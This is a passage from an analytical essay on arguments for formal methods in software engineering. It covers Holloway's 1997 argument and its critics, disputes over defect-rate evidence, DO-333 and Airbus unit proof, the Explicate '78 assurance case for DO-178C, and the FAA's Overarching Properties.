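The replacement argument seems to work better as an analogy. Mathematics has served other engineers well, so it will probably serve software engineers well too. By the definitions in Holloway's appendix, this is an inductive argument, which can make its conclusion probable but cannot prove it. Its strength depends on how closely software resembles what other engineers build, and the usual argument starts from two differences between them.

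However, one of those differences, the discontinuity of software, could have helped him. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a long-standing view that calculus suits physical systems because they are continuous, while logic suits software because software is not. Discontinuity is therefore a better reason than a definition to think that the mathematics of software would look something like formal methods.

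The definition covers either too much or too little. If "formal methods" means any mathematics that applies to software, then Q4 is true, but the conclusion gives no reason to prefer specifications and proofs to other mathematics. For example, Butler and Finelli used probability theory to work out how long a test of flight software would have to run. That mathematics was appropriate for software but involved no formal verification. If "formal methods" means the existing languages, theorem provers and other tools, then the conclusion is interesting, but Q4 is a claim about how well those tools fit the work, which a definition cannot settle.

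### What "appropriate" lets in

Holloway stressed the word "appropriate" because inaccurate or incomplete mathematics has caused disasters in traditional engineering. But engineers could accept the whole argument and change nothing, by judging that the available formal methods are not appropriate. Holloway half conceded this when he wrote that many current tools and techniques "more closely resemble the Wright Flyer than the 777". Cost, training and poor tools, the obstacles in the 1996 article, all affect whether a method is appropriate, so the new argument does not remove them. In the paper's title, Holloway wrote only that engineers should *consider* formal methods, which is easier to defend than Q5.

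iFACTS, a later British project, shows what choosing appropriate methods can involve. Jonathan Bowen, a longtime advocate of formal methods, describes it in a 2025 talk, *Formal Methods*. The system helps air traffic controllers predict where aircraft will go and detect conflicts. Its developers wrote the functional specification in Z, a formal notation, but used simple tables for the user interface and plain English for some other parts. They taught 75 people to read Z through a three-day course and about a week of practice. They used proof to rule out run-time errors in the code, which ran to about 150,000 lines, but did not consider it cost-effective to prove that the code met its specification. An engineer could not have derived any of these choices from Q1 to Q5.

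The new argument also has no special connection to safety. The usual argument depended on P7, which Holloway accepted only for systems where flaws are dangerous, and its strongest evidence concerned failure rates that only such systems need. Q1 to Q5 apply equally to people who write flight controls and games. The word "appropriate" might restore the difference, because more mathematics is appropriate when failure would kill people. But then the reason to use formal methods is the danger, which the five propositions do not mention. The danger was probably the best reason Holloway could give his audience of avionics engineers.

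### How others used the argument

In *Ten commandments revisited*, Bowen and Michael Hinchey (2005) reviewed ten guidelines for formal methods projects that they had published a decade earlier. They also summarized both arguments, agreeing that the usual one was flawed and needlessly complex and calling the replacement simple and logically valid. Their summary of the replacement left out the word "appropriate". Two of their guidelines fit well with Holloway's reluctance to attack testing: developers should keep their traditional methods, and should "test, test, and test again".

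Curt Clifton of the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology also presents the shorter version as a quotation from Holloway in the lecture slides *State of the Practice of Formal Methods*, and asks students whether they agree with it. The wording is not that of the 1997 paper. A Rose-Hulman quiz, *Formal Methods in Specification and Design Quiz 22*, includes a question about which parts students accept and which they reject. Gleirscher and Marmsoler cite the 1997 paper as saying that saving the cost of software errors has been the motive for formal methods and that formal methods should be a "cornerstone" of dependability, but the paper contains neither claim.

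Victor Yodaiken, a developer of real-time operating systems, objected to Bowen and Hinchey's summary in 2006. He asked whether anyone could imagine the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, or a supporter, arguing in this way that electrical engineers should use electromagnetic theory. They would not have needed to, because the theory solved the engineers' problems. On this view, mathematics becomes the mathematics of a discipline by being useful in it, and the argument is circular because one of its premises is that formal methods already have that position.

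The best reply is that formal methods have earned the position in some places. Engineers used them to find errors in published cache protocols and in the AAMP5's microcode, which were engineers' problems rather than theorists'. Holloway also originally called only for appropriate formal methods, so his argument doesn't commit anyone to a useless one. But this reply depends on the results of particular projects, and if those results are good enough, an advocate can present them directly and leave out the definition.

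Some supporters of mathematical software engineering have similar doubts. Maibaum (2009), in *Formal methods versus engineering*, points out that engineers reformulate mathematics for their own field rather than simply borrowing it from mathematicians, and suspects that nobody has yet done this properly for formal methods. According to *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018), engineers in other fields now use much of their mathematics through software tools, which even people with vocational training can operate. A mechanical engineer can calculate the forces on a part without proving any theorems. Alan Wassyng of McMaster University makes much the same comparison with other kinds of engineering as Holloway does, then warns readers who accepted it that perhaps they "agreed too quickly". In *Who Are We, and What Are We Doing Here?*, Wassyng complains that computer scientists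 get little feedback from engineers about which problems matter, and asks for experimentally validated methods that average practitioners can use.

Parnas, whom Holloway had credited with stating the replacement argument succinctly, came to distinguish sharply between formal methods and the mathematics that engineers use. Parnas (2011) draws this distinction in *The use of mathematics in software development* and says that the drastic improvement in quality and cost that researchers had predicted from formal methods "has never materialized". Parnas could still accept Q1 to Q3, since software engineers can need mathematics without needing the kind called formal methods.

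## The dispute over evidence, and Holloway's later work on assurance

In October 2017, engineers on the System Safety mailing list argued about how much formal methods improve software. Michael Pont, who helps companies build safety-related embedded systems, asked about a company that already follows an international safety standard but doesn't use formal methods. He asked how much more confidence it could gain from tools that check code against stated conditions, what would cut its defects by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and what the evidence was.

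Pont was thinking of small suppliers, where teams of ten people or fewer were building sensors and other safety-critical parts for highly automated cars, often at profit margins of about 2%. Many of these teams struggled just to follow the car industry's standard. Pont was open to formal methods and thought they might suit some high-end systems, but wanted tools and processes that had been shown to work for very small teams. Steve Tockey, another engineer on the list, agreed that companies would not change without a business benefit, such as fewer product recalls.

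### The defect rates

Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University had answered an earlier version of Pont's question with figures on error rates. One error per thousand lines of code counts as world-class in some areas of safety-critical software. The software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, had about 23 errors per thousand lines, of which 1.4 were safety-critical. Praxis, a British company known for formal methods, had achieved rates as low as one error per 25,000 lines.

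Praxis's best rate is 575 times better than the C-130J's but only 25 times better than the "world-class" rate. Whether formal methods reach Pont's factor of 100 therefore depends on which rate is used for comparison, and nobody supplied one for the company Pont had described. The figures also come from different products and teams, with no controls. Praxis may have had unusually good engineers, who would have made few errors with any method. Developers also count defects differently. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that one organization may record every defect, while another records only those it finds after unit testing, the testing of small pieces of code separately.

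Ladkin also counted compilers as formal methods, along with strong typing, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. By this definition formal methods have been hugely successful, but Pont's company almost certainly uses some already, so their success is little help in deciding whether to add specifications and proofs.

### Thomas's reply

Martyn Thomas, who founded Praxis in 1983, answered from industrial experience. Praxis had only 40 people when it first used a formal method, and it later risked its future on formal methods for an air traffic system and a system for landing navy helicopters. Thomas conceded that training is expensive, that most systems contain old components, and that some parts of most projects cannot be fully formalized. But he had found that formal methods dramatically reduced defects and gave stronger evidence than any other approach.

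This partly answers Pont, since Praxis was small, though larger than a team of ten. But it is the testimony of someone who built a business on the methods.

Thomas's other argument, about cyberattack, doesn't depend on defect rates. Engineers could once assume that failures happen at random, so a rare fault would not appear in every car of a fleet at once. Butler and Finelli's calculation relied on a similar assumption. But an attacker can search for the input that triggers a flaw and then send it to every car. A million random tests without a failure give little protection against this, whereas a proof covers every input.

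This seems to be the exchange's best argument for moving away from testing. But a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory does not stop an attacker who has stolen a password. The argument also gives Pont no estimate of how much safer a company's products would become.

Holloway joined the exchange to describe the advocate whose talk had repelled its audience. He said he was recounting history, not making an argument. The speaker had offered no credible evidence, but Holloway added that this did not mean none existed. Bad arguments for a claim should not convince anyone that it is true, he wrote, but "neither should they convince anyone that the claim is false". This is more careful than his 1997 paper, which described engineers as justified in denying a claim when its supporters had argued for it badly.

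### What comparative studies have found

Gleirscher and Marmsoler judged in 2020 that strong evidence for the usefulness of formal methods was scarce, largely anecdotal and rarely comparative. The exceptions they listed included a 1997 case study by Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton. According to Tian (2014), in *Empirical Software Engineering*, Pfleeger and Hatton studied a 200,000-line Praxis air traffic system built for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. *Comments on Formal Methods Application* describes their results as inconclusive. It also discusses an experiment by Sobel and Clarkson, who reported that students using formal analysis wrote better programs. Results from students may not apply to professional teams that already follow a safety standard.

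*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) reports a more recent experiment on how well proofs catch known errors. A unit proof covers one small piece of code, as a unit test does, but a program called a bounded model checker examines all of the code's possible executions up to a set limit. Using a blind procedure, the researchers put 89 known memory errors back into the code to see whether 73 unit proofs would expose them. They also found 19 new errors, and concluded that unit proofs are a cost-effective way to ensure memory safety.

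This is much better evidence than the two errors that Collins planted in the AAMP5 microprocessor. But it concerns only memory errors, which are among the easiest to specify. The experiment also did not compare teams that used proofs with teams that spent the same effort on more tests, which is the comparison Pont's company would need.

*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that formal methods eventually lower development costs. It describes how researchers chose tools for an existing project after asking its engineers what they would accept. The study was not designed to measure the tools' effect on defects.

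### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

Under DO-178B, Airbus needed the authorities' agreement before it could replace tests with proofs. DO-178C, the 2011 edition, came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which sets out when proof can count as evidence. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists Kelly Hayhurst of NASA as a co-chair of the group responsible for the supplement.

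For critical software, testers normally have to measure how much of the code their tests have run. Code that never runs may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code has no purpose. This measurement makes no sense for a proof, which does not run the code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe the four checks that DO-333 puts in its place:

- Engineers prove that the code meets each requirement, and justify every assumption in the proof.
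- They show that the requirements cover all input conditions and all outputs.
- They show that outputs depend only on the inputs that the designers intended.
- Reviewers look for code that no requirement calls for. They cannot leave this to formal analysis.

Airbus uses a technique it calls unit proof in place of some unit testing. During design, an engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. Another step produces the C code, and a theorem prover then tries to show that the code satisfies the contract.

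Suppose a function has to limit a command x to between −30 and 30. The contract would require the output to be x when x is in that range, 30 when x is above it and −30 when x is below it. If the engineer forgot the requirement for x below −30, the code could still satisfy the other two requirements. The check that the requirements cover all input conditions would reveal the gap.

Airbus has used unit proof for parts of the software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It still tests how the parts work together, because it writes the higher-level requirements in ordinary language. It also checks that the compiler preserves what the engineers proved about the C code. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figures, and one of their co-authors worked at Airbus. Dassault-Aviation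 used proof to check how flight control software handles abnormal inputs. It could not compare the costs of proof and testing, because engineers had previously done that job by manual analysis.

In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system to show other companies what such evidence looks like. They did not attempt a complete certification.

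### The argument hidden in DO-178C

Holloway had meanwhile begun to examine the guidance itself. A company that follows DO-178C has to meet a list of objectives. Rushby (2017) counts 71 for the most critical software (Level A) and 26 for Level D, the least critical level that has any. Holloway (2015) observed in *Explicate ‘78* that the text does not directly explain how meeting these objectives makes software safe enough to fly. He set out to write down the missing assurance case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety.

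The FAA and NASA agreed to the project in September 2012. The final report, by Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, starts with Level D and works up. Simplified, the main Level D argument is:

1. The high-level software requirements properly refine the system requirements that the software has to meet.
2. The executable code properly refines the high-level requirements.
3. Therefore, given a sound safety process for the whole aircraft, the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety.

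At Level D, the support for statement 1 is that the high-level requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system requirements, and can be traced to them. Level C adds that the high-level requirements are verifiable, conform to standards, and have accurate algorithms. If the Level D conditions are enough to establish statement 1, it is unclear why Level C needs more.

When Holloway and Graydon could not find the reason for an objective in the guidance, which happened often, they wrote only a trivial link between the evidence and the conclusion, because they had decided to speculate as little as possible. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C had largely agreed that the objectives were necessary, but not on why. Holloway and Graydon expected that supplying their own reasons would start fights and derail the project.

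They concluded that the main arguments seem generally adequate, but that nobody can judge the supporting ones without the details of a real product. They also stressed how much DO-178C leaves to others. A company can follow the guidance perfectly and still produce software that correctly implements dangerous system requirements. The guidance also has no objective that directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete.

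For DO-333, they wrote out only the support for statement 1 at Level D. It had the same form as before, with an added assumption about formal notation and some more justifications. Here, at least, formal methods are another way to support the same premises rather than a new argument for safety.

### Whether the standards work

Writing out an argument doesn't show that following DO-178C makes aircraft safer. In May 2014 Holloway and Patrick Graydon held a workshop on how to find out whether it does.

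Moy and Ledinot call DO-178B successful because, since its introduction in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Graydon and Holloway find such arguments from history unconvincing. Careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software, without one causing the other. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. The record Moy and Ledinot cite also leaves out accidents in which software correctly carried out a bad requirement. Graydon and Holloway cite some evidence that bad requirements are the bigger problem.

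Graydon and Holloway found no agreement even on what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might limit the uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out, or give officials the power to demand changes. Testing for these effects requires different studies. For example, researchers could ask whether assessors interpret a requirement in the same way. This would expose a problem if the assessors disagreed, but it could not show that the requirement does any good. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the community would need several kinds of evidence, and that companies would have to share data they now keep private.

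In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) sketched studies of whether regulators need more competence when a standard sets goals instead of prescribing activities.

So nobody had properly measured the baseline in Pont's question either. A manager who rejects formal methods for lack of evidence and uses a standard instead is relying on something whose effect is also largely unknown.

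### Proofs about arguments

Some researchers, including Rushby, wanted to write assurance cases in formal logic so that a machine could check them. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) surveyed twenty papers that proposed this. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem in assurance cases that formal logic could solve. Gleirscher and Marmsoler present the survey as a late response to Holloway and Butler's 1996 request for data. But Graydon studied proofs of safety arguments, not of software, so the survey does not count against results like those at Airbus.

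Graydon uses a fictional Desert Bank to illustrate an error that a machine would miss. Given that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program concludes that Desert Bank is next to a river. The logic is fine, but the premises use "bank" in two senses.

Real safety arguments seem to fail in similar ways. In a 2006 review, Holloway, William Greenwell, John Knight and Jacob Pease examined three of them. By Graydon's count, they found 45 fallacies, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and 10 of ambiguous language. None of the seven kinds they found was strictly a flaw of logical form. Human reviewers are not reliable either, since two of them each missed fallacies that the other spotted. Graydon proposed experiments to measure whether machine checking would save reviewers time or catch errors they miss.

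Holloway's main charge in 1997 was that the usual argument for formal methods begged the question. Graydon lists begging the question as a formal fallacy, and a machine can detect it if the same symbol stands for the conclusion and a premise. In the usual argument, the conclusion and the premise were different sentences, so someone would have had to notice that they made nearly the same claim before a machine could detect the fallacy.

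### The Overarching Properties

The FAA also wanted a simpler basis for approval than long lists of objectives. A working group that began with an FAA workshop in 2015 reduced them to three Overarching Properties, and Holloway and Graydon say that their work on DO-178C contributed to the first draft. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), give the full definitions. In plainer words, they are:

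- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people concerned want and what safety and regulations require.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description says, under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Formal verification mainly supports Correctness, but a failed proof can also expose a gap in Intent, as in the phone book example.

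The group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a system has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so in 2019 the group published only the description of the properties. Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019) explains them in detail but is not official guidance. Under DO-178C, a company and a regulator agree on how to meet known objectives. With the Overarching Properties, the company also has to propose the objectives and argue that they are enough.

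Daw and Holloway say that projects are already using the properties successfully. They list fourteen examples, including a drone geofencing system, code generators and several systems based on machine learning. One example is a neural network that monitored the health of an aircraft battery. Its engineers established Innocuity but could not fully show Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that their data were representative. This result is useful because it identified what was missing. However, Daw or Holloway co-wrote papers on more than half of the examples, and a list of applications does not show that the approach leads to better decisions than DO-178C does. Showing that would take the kind of study Graydon and Holloway had called for.

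Daw and Holloway also warn against defining the properties mathematically too soon in order to automate assurance cases. For new technology, they want people to work out by hand what counts as sufficient reasoning before anyone automates it.

### Links to the 1990s papers

Holloway directly endorsed the 1996 article in his 2017 message. The final report on DO-178C and the 2025 paper on the Overarching Properties cite neither that article nor the 1997 paper, so they are linked to his earlier work only by a similar method. In 1997 he reduced the usual case for formal methods to fifteen propositions and asked whether they supported the conclusion. He and Graydon later did much the same with DO-178C.

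Holloway also remained interested in arguments. In *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, the slides for a May 2015 talk, Holloway (2015) warned of "grave dangers" in emphasizing evidence over argument. Pont had asked for evidence, and an argument alone would not have answered the question. But Holloway had a point, because the defect rates were not enough to answer it either without an argument that the projects were comparable.
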